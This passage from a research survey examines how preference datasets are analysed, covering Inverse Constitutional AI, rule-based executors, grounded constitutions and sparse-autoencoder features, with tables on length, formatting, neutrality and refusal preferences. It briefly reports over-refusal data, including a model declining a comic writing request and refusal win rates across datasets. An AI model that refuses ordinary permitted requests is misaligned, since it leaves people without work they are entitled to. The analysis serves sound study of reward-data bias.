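Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The chosen response gives four steps with cold water and salt, and the rejected one recommends a professional cleaner. Given both responses and the choice, a language model proposes rules of at most ten words. The rules might select the response that gives practical steps, that uses a numbered list, or that avoids recommending professionals. All three fit the choice, so this pair alone can't show which is right.

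By default, Findeis and colleagues prompt the model twice about each pair, because a single prompt seldom produced both favourable and unfavourable traits. In one prompt, they ask for likely rules. In the other, they tell the model that the annotator was trying to find bad responses, and ask for rules that pick out a bad trait.

Many of the resulting rules are near-duplicates. The algorithm converts each rule into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors by k-means clustering, and draws one rule at random from each group. Suppose it draws "Select the response that gives practical steps". A language model then applies this principle to the pairs without seeing the labels. It picks the response that the principle favours or answers that the principle isn't relevant. Six invented pairs might go like this:

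| Request | Response A | Response B | Principle favours | Annotator chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a wine stain | Four steps | Advice to call a cleaner | A | A | Correct |
| Fix a dripping tap | Why taps drip | How to change the washer | B | B | Correct |
| Name the capital of Peru | "Lima" | "The capital is Lima" | Neither | B | Not relevant |
| Cope with the death of a dog | List of things to do | Condolences | A | B | Incorrect |
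| Poach an egg | Steps with times | History of the dish | A | A | Correct |
| Write a poem about autumn | Rhyming poem | Free verse | Neither | A | Not relevant |

The principle applies to four of the six pairs, so its relevance (or coverage) is 67%. It agrees with the annotator's choice in three of those four, so its accuracy (or win rate when differing) is 75%.

The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels. By default it also discards those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, which removes rare attributes even if people feel strongly about them. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, here 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing this difference by the number of pairs gives the win-loss margin, which Feedback Forensics later used for its fixed traits. The top n principles become the constitution, sometimes after another round of clustering to remove repetition.

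In the final check, a language model receives the whole constitution and two responses, and must choose at random if no principle applies. If the constitution contained only the principle about practical steps, the model would judge three of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly. It would guess on the other two, getting one right on average.

### Planted principles

To test whether the algorithm can recover known rules, Findeis and colleagues built three sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three principles. In the first set, the labels favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. In the second, they favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third set reversed the preferences in the second. The table shows the share of labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced, averaged over six runs. The default judge picks the better response without a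 constitution.

| Planted preferences | With constitution | Default judge | Default judge, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | 87% | 38% | 62% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Untruthful, useless, impolite | 84% | 0% | 100% |

The constitutions often closely matched the planted rules. But the researchers scored them on the same 30 pairs used to generate them, and every pair illustrated one of the rules, with no disagreement between annotators. The test shows that ICAI can find simple regularities, including ones the model would not favour by default, in data much cleaner than real preference data.

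On the cats set, a constitution of one principle reproduced 52% of the labels, three principles 75%, five 87% and ten 90%. Three principles would be enough in theory, but only if the algorithm found exactly the right three, so the researchers chose five.

When the researchers skipped testing the guesses and drew principles at random from the clusters, accuracy on the cats set fell from 87% to 52%. A language model's explanation of one choice is therefore weak evidence about a dataset until somebody has checked it on other pairs.

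### Normal and reversed labels

The researchers ran a harder test on AlpacaEval's 648 human-labelled pairs, scoring the constitutions on pairs that the algorithm had not seen. They used both the original labels and a copy with every label reversed. GPT-4o wrote and applied the constitutions.

| Labels | Pairs used to extract principles | With constitution | Default judge | Default judge, answers reversed |
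|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 68% | 73% | 28% |
| Reversed | 65 | 66% | 27% | 72% |
| Reversed | 324 | 61% | 34% | about 66% (by subtraction) |

On the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators slightly more often without a constitution. Its default judgments were already similar to theirs, so 68% agreement isn't evidence that the five principles explain the annotators' choices. GPT-4o might have agreed about as often if given five generic principles.

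The reversed labels remove this difficulty, because GPT-4o can match them only by acting against its usual preferences. The constitution clearly made it do so. Yet reversing the default judge's answers, which amounts to a single instruction to choose the worse response, worked even better. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's preferences may make it take on an "opposite persona", even in comparisons that the principles don't cover. If so, much of the 66% accuracy comes from GPT-4o recognising that the labels are reversed, and is weak evidence about the individual principles.

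Using five times as many pairs did not raise accuracy. The accuracy of the default judge's reversed answers also fell by about six points, so the larger test set was probably harder. A small reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 38% accuracy with the smaller set and 50% with the larger one, so ICAI can adapt to unusual labels with less data than that reward model needed.

Most real datasets lie between these extremes. For HH-RLHF, the researchers extracted constitutions from 100 helpful and 100 harmless pairs and applied each to 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. Both kinds of constitution beat the default judge. All the constitutions for harmless pairs included a principle against promoting illegal acts, while those for helpful pairs often favoured a helpful tone and engagement with the user.

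### Constitutions for people and groups

A constitution could also summarise one person's taste. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two Chatbot Arena users who had voted 12 and 9 times. The default judge matched 10 of the first user's votes, and the user's own constitution matched an average of 11.2. For the second user, the figures were 8 and 8.5. The gains were about one vote or less and were measured on the same votes that produced the constitutions, so they are little evidence of distinct personal principles.

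The researchers also compared two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. Group A ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and Group B ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Group A's constitution reproduced 77% of Group A's choices, compared with 58% for the default judge and 50% for Group B's constitution. Group B's constitution reproduced 61% of Group B's choices, compared with 57% for the default judge. Group A's principles emphasised concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detailed descriptions.

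However, the researchers kept only pairs in which Group A had chosen Mistral-7b or Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b. Any principle that describes how Mistral-7b writes would reproduce Group A's choices, even if other people liked that style just as much. The constitutions could therefore describe the two models more than the two groups. Extracting constitutions from other participants who chose Mistral-7b or rejected Llama-2-7b would help distinguish these explanations.

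### Biases in 13,000 preferences

ICAI can also generate candidate principles for a larger audit. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected those that looked like undesirable biases, and had GPT-4o mini apply them to 13,253 preferences. Each cell in the table gives the coverage, the win rate when the two responses differ on the principle, and the win-loss margin in points, which can be calculated from the other two.

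| Select the response that … | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115) | PRISM (7,490) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80%, 52%, +4 | 97%, 57%, +14 | 97%, 58%, +15 |
| contains redundant information | 7%, 45%, −1 | 13%, 40%, −3 | 3%, 35%, −1 |
| provides a numbered list format | 12%, 73%, +6 | 46%, 62%, +11 | 18%, 72%, +8 |
| feels more casual and friendly | 67%, 44%, −8 | 61%, 43%, −8 | 75%, 41%, −13 |
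| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 11%, 59%, +2 | 11%, 57%, +2 | 31%, 49%, −1 |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 5%, 28%, −2 | 10%, 38%, −2 | 26%, 37%, −7 |
| is overly general and vague | 16%, 30%, −6 | 10%, 27%, −4 | 23%, 26%, −11 |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 2%, 50%, 0 | 10%, 41%, −2 | 46%, 58%, +7 |

The wording of the first principle overstates the result. GPT-4o mini applied it to 97% of PRISM pairs despite the 50-word limit there, so it was probably picking the longer response, whether or not either was too long. Annotators tended to choose longer responses in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but they usually rejected the more redundant one. They may therefore have preferred additional content, which isn't obviously a bias.

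The neutrality principle applies to 2.2% of AlpacaEval pairs and 46.2% of PRISM pairs, probably because PRISM participants held conversations about values and controversial topics. AlpacaEval's 50% win rate is based on about 14 pairs, so it is almost uninformative. PRISM's 58% win rate is based on about 3,460 pairs and has a standard error of less than 1 point. Chatbot Arena's win rate, 41%, is also clearly below half. Whether annotators favour neutrality may depend on the question, since visitors who want information could see a neutral reply as evasive.

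Findeis and colleagues also report a preference for assertive answers in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, responses that took a definitive stance without nuance won 57% of the time, but those that avoided acknowledging complexity won only 38%. These principles sound alike but have opposite results. They may apply to different pairs, or the wording may affect the language model's judgments, because "definitive" can read as praise and "avoids acknowledging" as criticism. The AlpacaEval result for a definitive stance comes from about 70 pairs and is within two standard errors of 50%.

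The researchers caution that failing to find a bias is not evidence that the dataset is unbiased. Social and cultural biases may affect few pairs and have other plausible explanations, so a search for widely applicable principles can easily miss them.

### From a list to a decision

The principles in any list can conflict. In the invented example of the grieving dog owner, suppose a constitution favours practical steps, acknowledging the user's feelings, and a warm tone. The first principle favours the response that lists things to do, and the other two favour the response that offers condolences. The constitution doesn't specify which response to prefer.

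*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides preference reconstruction into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), the executor is a language model that reads the constitution and both responses. It might choose a response that offers condolences because it considers sympathy more important after a death, even though no principle mentions this.

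A transparent executor follows a fixed rule instead. A majority vote would choose the condolences two to one. A priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training pairs, so it would choose the list if that were the principle favoring practical steps. Clifford and colleagues also trained decision trees, which check one principle after another, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees.

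They tested these executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models, using constitutions of 30 principles. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and model, all on held-out pairs. ICAI+ is their revised method for finding principles.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
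| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 53%, so the constitution does constrain both, but the answers still depend a lot on which method applies it.

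The accuracies also show that whatever the judge added to the principles brought it only a little closer to the annotators than the majority vote was. When the two executors disagree, exactly one matches the human label. That was the judge in about 15.2% of pairs and the majority vote in 11.4%, so the judge was right in about 57% of their disagreements.

Some of that advantage may have come from the user's request. The researchers' prompt for the judge includes the request as a separate item, while the annotator's prompt has fields only for the two samples. If the samples don't include the request, the annotator has to apply each principle without knowing what the user wanted. The comparison of executors also doesn't test a judge without a constitution. The AlpacaEval results from Findeis and colleagues suggest that such a judge might do about as well, in which case we could learn little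 about the principles from the 64.5%.

The majority vote also overfit more than the judge. It reproduced 69.5% of the labels on the training pairs, compared with the judge's 66.4%, but only 60.7% on new pairs. Clifford and colleagues had picked the 30 principles one at a time to maximise the majority vote's training accuracy, which let very narrow principles into the constitution. When DeepSeek v3.1 Chat analysed AlpacaEval, the median selected principle applied to two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The principles' median accuracy was 100% on training pairs and about 60% on new ones. One principle favoured more specific hashtags.

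The single decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. To reproduce a majority vote among d principles, with d odd, a tree must check at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A before it can output A. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unknown, so each endpoint that outputs A covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. Response A wins in 2^(d−1) combinations, so the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or 16,384 with 29 principles. A tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles, much like a priority vote. With ICAI+ principles, the tree and the priority vote gave the same answer 95.5% of the time.

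If annotators' choices depend on many small considerations, counting votes should work better than following the single best principle. The accuracies roughly fit this, but the gap between the majority and priority votes was only about 1 to 2 points.

### What ICAI+ changes

ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and quickly drops principles that seldom apply or predict poorly. In most runs, a principle needed coverage of at least 2% or 4% and accuracy of at least 55%. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a language model rewrites it using examples of pairs where it succeeded and pairs where it failed. For example, the principle about practical steps might become "gives practical steps, unless the user mainly needs sympathy".

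The new principles apply to far more pairs. With GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, the median coverage of the selected principles rose from 4% to 80% of training pairs. On new pairs, the majority vote gained about 4 points on average and nearly matched the judge, which gained only 1 point. In a separate test, constitutions of rewritten principles did better than those of principles that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting itself seems to help.

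Wider coverage, however, makes the principles harder to interpret. One ICAI+ constitution for AlpacaEval starts with a preference for "the most correct and complete essential information", with an exception for excessive detail. Like Sharma and colleagues' broad features, this principle is close to a general judgment of which response is better. The corresponding ICAI constitution includes "Uses bullet points", which is less predictive but describes a feature that an analyst can check.

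Many rewritten principles also include exceptions for user requests, such as a request for brevity. These exceptions make the principles more sensible, but an annotator must see the prompt to apply them properly.

### The same principle in different models

Two language models, like two people, may interpret a principle such as "more professional language" differently. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues sampled 10 principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. On average, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they favoured the same response in 72.2% of cases.

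When the same model applied the same principles again, it favoured the same response 80.5% of the time, even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable. So about 19.5 of the 27.8 points of disagreement between models could come from this instability. The remaining 8 points are better evidence that models interpret the principles differently.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat favoured the same response 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65–67% of the time. An audit that uses a capable annotator may therefore transfer better to other capable models than one would expect from the average.

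ICAI+ barely changed agreement. Agreement on the favoured response rose to 73.0%, while agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, mostly because of GPT-5.4 nano. The exceptions may make the principles easier for a weak model to misread.

Findeis and colleagues had found similar losses when they moved a whole constitution between models. GPT-4o reproduced 70% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels with its best constitution. With the same constitution, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 59% and Claude 3 Haiku 60%, up from 24% and 37% without it. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced only 39% with GPT-4o's constitutions, compared with 36% without them. It could apply such principles to the small planted sets but apparently couldn't follow them on realistic pairs.

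### Why different constitutions fit equally well

Clifford and colleagues applied the original ICAI method to PRISM, using two models to extract principles. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat's constitution included understanding the user's concern, focusing on relationships and fully embodying a character. GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, suggesting regular maintenance and giving practical advice on cash flow. Each model then judged new pairs with its own constitution. DeepSeek reproduced 65.7% of the labels and GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their accuracies were so close, so the example doesn't show how often such different constitutions perform equally well.

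Correlated attributes are one cause. Suppose that in 100 pairs, "more detailed" and "gives practical steps" favour the same response 90 times, and annotators choose that response 60 times. In the other 10 pairs the principles disagree, and each matches the annotators' choice five times. Both then have an accuracy of 65%. Only those 10 pairs help show which principle matters, and an accuracy estimated from 10 pairs has a standard error of about 16 points. If the two principles always favoured the same response, the data would support both equally, even if every annotator cared only about practical steps.

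The judge that applies the principles adds another source of ambiguity. If it already agrees with most annotators, it can reach the same accuracy with very different lists, because it falls back on its own preferences where a list gives no guidance. Narrow principles make this easier. For example, a principle about cash flow has no effect on most pairs, so it can be replaced with one about meal descriptions with little change in accuracy.

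The principles ICAI produces also depend on random choices inside the algorithm. In six runs on different samples of the original AlpacaEval labels, three constitutions contained principles favouring verbose or redundant answers and one contained a principle favouring concise answers, so a single run could have produced either result.

Different principles can explain the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Findeis and colleagues accept that a principle's accuracy therefore can't show that any annotator used it. They argue that a harmful principle with high accuracy is still worth knowing about, since a reward model trained on the data might learn it. That seems right, and it suggests treating constitutions as lists of possible explanations. Principles that recur across samples, discoverers and executors deserve more confidence than those that appear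 once, although a principle nobody followed could also recur because attributes are correlated.

### Starting from people's own reasons

Some datasets record why annotators chose a response, which reduces the need to infer their reasons from the choice alone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes that they have a "flurk" in their "glooben". One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which annotators preferred, names the two unknown words and asks for more context. The annotators wrote that the preferred response was more considerate and that the other seemed a little snarky and dismissive. A language model given only the choice might instead infer a preference for detail.

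Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), has a language model turn such written reasons into general principles. It then clusters the principles, summarises the five most central ones in each cluster, and tests the summaries on the labels. A principle's score is

correct votes / (relevant votes + 9)

The added 9 keeps rare principles from ranking high by luck. A principle that applies to only one pair and is right scores 10%, while one that is right in 200 of 300 relevant pairs scores 65%.

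Five of the ten principles in the final constitution come from these reasons. The other five come from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave, which they wrote before using the models. Bell and colleagues added these because annotators rarely mention a quality that every response already has. In their keyword count, fairness appeared in 0.7% of HelpSteer2's reasons and 11.5% of PRISM's descriptions, while directness appeared in 14.2% of the reasons and 8.3% of the descriptions. But the datasets also had different instructions and prompts, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the difference is due to qualities the responses shared.

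In a survey, 51 people compared GCAI's constitution with an ICAI constitution extracted from HelpSteer2. For their own use, 41 preferred GCAI's. On moral grounding, 43 favored GCAI's, 2 favored ICAI's, and 6 rated them equal. But ICAI's list had no principle on safety or ethics, and several of its ten principles were variations on giving a clear, detailed answer. All 70 comments that valued safety, ethics or fairness accompanied a preference for GCAI's constitution, and PRISM is the more likely source of its principles on those subjects. The survey therefore doesn't show how much the written reasons helped.

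Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and had no significant preference for either constitution's. Their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven criteria, fairness, where ICAI's principles scored higher. Bell and colleagues conclude that people respond to a constitution as a whole. A constitution that covers both clarity and harm may well appeal more than one that covers clarity ten times, even if each principle is equally acceptable.

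Neither survey tests whether GCAI better explains the original choices. People can prefer a constitution because it describes how they want AI to behave, whether or not it describes why HelpSteer2's annotators chose as they did. A more direct test would leave out the PRISM half and compare the reconstruction accuracy of principles drawn from written reasons with that of principles drawn from labels alone. Even a better score would not be conclusive, since several constitutions may fit the data equally well, as Bell and colleagues concede.

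For datasets without written reasons, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Democratic ICAI* using a structured debate between personas to gather several competing explanations for each choice. They argue that ICAI's single-pass explanations miss much of what goes into a complex decision. A debate could produce candidate principles that a single prompt would overlook. But the personas did not make the original choices, so their arguments are guesses that need testing against other pairs. Movva and colleagues, who compared their method directly with ICAI, instead use sparse autoencoders to look for differences between the responses before anyone tries to explain the choice.

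## Features learned from the pairs without a prepared list

Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses, had a language model describe each recurring difference, and used the preference labels only at the end. They did this for seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data behind the open model Tülu 3.

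### From two responses to 32 features

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per response, and subtract one response's vector from the other's:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Whatever the two responses share largely cancels, much as constant attributes do in the Bradley–Terry formula. But nobody can read the result, because no single number stands for politeness or bullet points. The autoencoder therefore rewrites the difference as 32 numbers, called features, and tries to rebuild the original from them. Leaving out constant terms, this is

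z = top(W e_Δ), ê_Δ = D z

W and D are tables of learned weights, z holds the 32 features, and "top" sets all but the largest values to zero. In a batch of B pairs, the network keeps the 4 × B largest values, so a pair has four active features on average. Because so few features are active, the network rebuilds the differences best if each feature captures something that recurs in many pairs.

Training minimises L₈ + L₃₂, where L₈ is the error when the network uses only the first eight features and L₃₂ is the error when it uses all 32. This pushes broad differences into the first eight features and leaves finer ones to the rest.

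Suppose someone asks for ideas for a birthday dinner. Response A is a list of five restaurants, and response B is a paragraph about cooking with local, organic food. The pair might get +0.8 on a feature for lists and −0.6 on a feature for sustainability, where the minus sign means B has more of it. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. When Movva and colleagues tried that restriction, the network learned many differences twice, once for each response.

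Researchers often use autoencoders with tens of thousands of features to study the inside of language models. Here, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 did not improve predictions of the labels, but it raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. The choice of 32 therefore sets the level of detail, and responses may differ in more than 32 ways.

A feature's prevalence is the share of pairs in which it is active. Because the average number of active features per pair is fixed at four, the average prevalence across all 32 features is always about 4/32, or 12.5%. Even if every pair in a dataset consisted of two near-copies, the autoencoder would still activate four features per pair on average. So prevalence helps rank the differences within a dataset, but doesn't show whether paired responses differ more in one dataset than in another.

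### Describing a feature and testing the description

To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with values in the feature's top 5% and writes a short phrase for what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5 mini, the LLM annotator, then applies each phrase to 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. It answers +1 if the phrase fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The phrase's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values:

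fidelity = corr(zⱼ, annotator's answer)

Movva and colleagues keep the phrase with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

This threshold is low, since with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, so the annotator's answers account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing a three-way answer with a continuous number, and part from annotator errors. Still, a phrase such as "refuses user's request" only loosely describes what the network measures. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

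Simpler ways of summarising the embeddings did worse. On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 for the embedding dimensions with the most variance and 4.9 for principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data. These counts are approximate, since the full lists contain 160 features that passed, or about 23 per dataset.

Movva and colleagues also reran the method on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random seed, and report that most features had a close counterpart. They give examples but no match rate, and some of the examples match only loosely. One pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature for brief, unspecific answers. These checks were new in the version presented at ICLR in 2026, which has the same main numerical results as the October 2025 version.

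### From features to preferences

The labels come in at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so βⱼ describes how the feature relates to the choice between responses of similar length. The regression doesn't control for the other features, so the coefficient for cautious wording, for instance, may include some of the effect of refusals.

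To make the results easier to read, Movva and colleagues replace zⱼ with 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, leave out pairs in which the feature is inactive, and average the change in A's chance of winning:

Δwin = average of [σ(α + βⱼ + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

Δwin compares having more of a feature with having less of it, so it is about twice the amount by which the win rate when differing exceeds 50%. For example, if the response with more of the feature wins 60% of the time, response A wins 60% of the pairs in which it has more and 40% of those in which it has less, so Δwin is 20 points.

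### What varies in each dataset

The first two steps use no labels, so they describe only the measurable preferences. For each of four datasets, the table lists the four most prevalent features that have an accepted description.

| Dataset | Most prevalent differences |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (45%); brief answers without explanation (25%); answering without clarifying questions (25%); cautious framing (22%) |
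| HH-RLHF | Apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of content (26%); detailed answers (25%); direct advice instead of clarifying questions (24%); uncertainty or deflection (23%) |
| PRISM | Follow-up questions (27%); neutral tone without personal opinions (24%); informative answers instead of refusals or brief acknowledgments (23%); definitive opinions (22%) |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (27%); practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique (24%); traditional, cautious choices (20%); not emphasising community (17%) |

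PRISM's other features show the same pattern. Three concern whether the response mentions being an AI or an assistant, and others concern whether it gives any real information on abortion or on Israel and Palestine. Community Alignment's responses differ in whether they bring up luxury, budgets, technology, food, nature or education, and it has no feature for refusals.

Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the responses were sampled. PRISM's 21 models differ in how readily they refuse and how they talk about themselves, while Community Alignment's responses came from a single model and varied in theme but not in style. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible.

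Before paying annotators, a team that wanted to learn whether bereaved users prefer religious or secular comfort could generate candidate responses, look for a feature about religion, and change the sampling if there was none.

A missing feature is harder to interpret than one that appears. The attribute may be the same in both responses of every pair. It may also be too rare to be captured by one of the 32 features, the embeddings may not represent it, or its description may have failed the fidelity test. The team would learn more by also asking an LLM annotator how often the responses differ in religious content.

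Factual accuracy is probably missing from the learned features because of the embeddings, which Movva and colleagues think are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Partly for that reason, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Their results therefore can't be compared with the large margin for factual correctness that Findeis and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena.

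### What annotators chose

In the table, the win rate follows from Δwin.

| Dataset | Feature | Δwin, points | Win rate when differing | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 59.5% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 43% | 23% |
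| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 72% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 46% | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 68% | 24% |
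| Community Alignment | Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 | 33% | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% | 16% |

The sizes are only roughly comparable across datasets. For example, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each PRISM turn, which should make preferences look stronger than they would between responses with similar scores.

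In Feedback Forensics, refusals won only 13% of the pairs that differed in refusal. The Chatbot Arena result from Movva and colleagues looks milder, but the two can be reconciled. A language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of their pairs, so the refusal feature, which is active in 16%, must also respond to something else, such as partial or reluctant answers. Feedback Forensics found that 7% of its Arena pairs differed in refusal. If refusals win 13% of those pairs and the remaining 9% where the feature is active split evenly, the overall win rate is about 34%. The two studies used different samples from Chatbot Arena, so the match may be partly luck, but both give a win-loss margin of about −5 points.

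Movva and colleagues call this preference potentially unsafe, because in the pairs with the largest values one response typically refuses a toxic request and the other fulfils it. They made a reward model safer by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs. Some of the refusals they print are debatable, though. In one, a model declines to write a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and a voter could have rejected that refusal simply because they wanted the dark humour.

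Results for sexual content are also less consistent than the refusal result suggests. Responses without sexual descriptions or roleplay had a Δwin of −14, which persisted after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. But a separate feature for producing erotic content instead of refusing had a Δwin of only +1.

The researchers warn that a model could learn from HH-RLHF to avoid expressing any uncertainty, instead of learning to give a helpful answer where possible. The feature combines uncertainty with deflection. Chehbouni and colleagues found many confused or evasive replies in the harmless part of this dataset, and annotators may have rejected those without objecting to honest statements of how certain an answer is. The results for clarifying questions are also mixed. Giving direct advice instead of asking such questions had a Δwin of +7, but giving specific,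 actionable details, including targeted clarifying questions, had +6, and asking the user "why" had +4.

PRISM participants tended to reject both definitive opinions and refusals to give one. Movva and colleagues infer from this that people prefer a balanced answer that presents several viewpoints. That would fit the preference for neutrality that Findeis and colleagues found in the same dataset. But a feature for leaving out one side's arguments had a Δwin of zero, so participants may have cared more about a neutral tone than about hearing both sides.

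### Why sustainability lost

The sustainability result in Community Alignment could easily mislead readers into thinking that annotators disliked environmentally friendly advice, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

From the pairs, a simpler explanation seems to be that the model brought up the environment when nobody had asked about it, probably because it was instructed to represent diverse values. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the chosen response suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. When another user wanted help building a first website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

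Responses that emphasised community, technology, economics, luxury, well-being, education or the arts also tended to lose. If annotators had objected to environmentalism in particular, that would not explain why responses on so many unrelated themes lost too.

Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, since sustainability lost more heavily than most of the other themes. The effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which suggests their values had some influence. To separate the influence of values from that of irrelevance, researchers could repeat the analysis on prompts where the environment matters to the answer, such as questions about heating a house.

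If nearly all the training pairs that mention sustainability do so where it is off-topic, a reward model could learn to mark down any mention of it rather than only off-topic ones. It would then also mark down sustainability in an answer about home heating, where it is relevant.

### The same attribute in different datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so a feature from one has no exact equivalent in another. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues picked 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5 mini judge them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. They left out results for features that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

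Concrete, direct answers and structured formatting tended to win across datasets. Several other features changed direction:

- Flippant jokes raised the chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF.
- An informal, expressive tone did well in Chatbot Arena, but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM.
- A critical stance that emphasised harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

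Reddit and Chatbot Arena often showed similar preferences, which differed from those in the three datasets that relied on recruited annotators. People who visit a website for their own purposes may want entertainment more than annotators recruited to evaluate a model do. The responses differ too. Reddit's are comments written by people, and a joke that gets hundreds of upvotes is probably better than one from the models behind HH-RLHF.

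Refusals provide the most consequential conflict. These features come from four separate autoencoders, so their directions are more informative than their sizes.

| Dataset | Feature | Δwin, points | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
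| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

Developers often combine preference datasets for training. Suppose one combined equal numbers of pairs with these features from Chatbot Arena, where the refusal won 34.5% of the time, and PKU-SafeRLHF, where it won 67%. Refusals would win about 51% of the combined pairs. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt would learn almost no preference for or against refusals, which matches neither group of annotators. A better reward model might favor refusals only on prompts where refusing is right, but its training data would still contain contradictory labels on similar harmful requests.

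Annotators also disagree within a dataset. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each annotator, assuming that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

βⱼ,ₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²)

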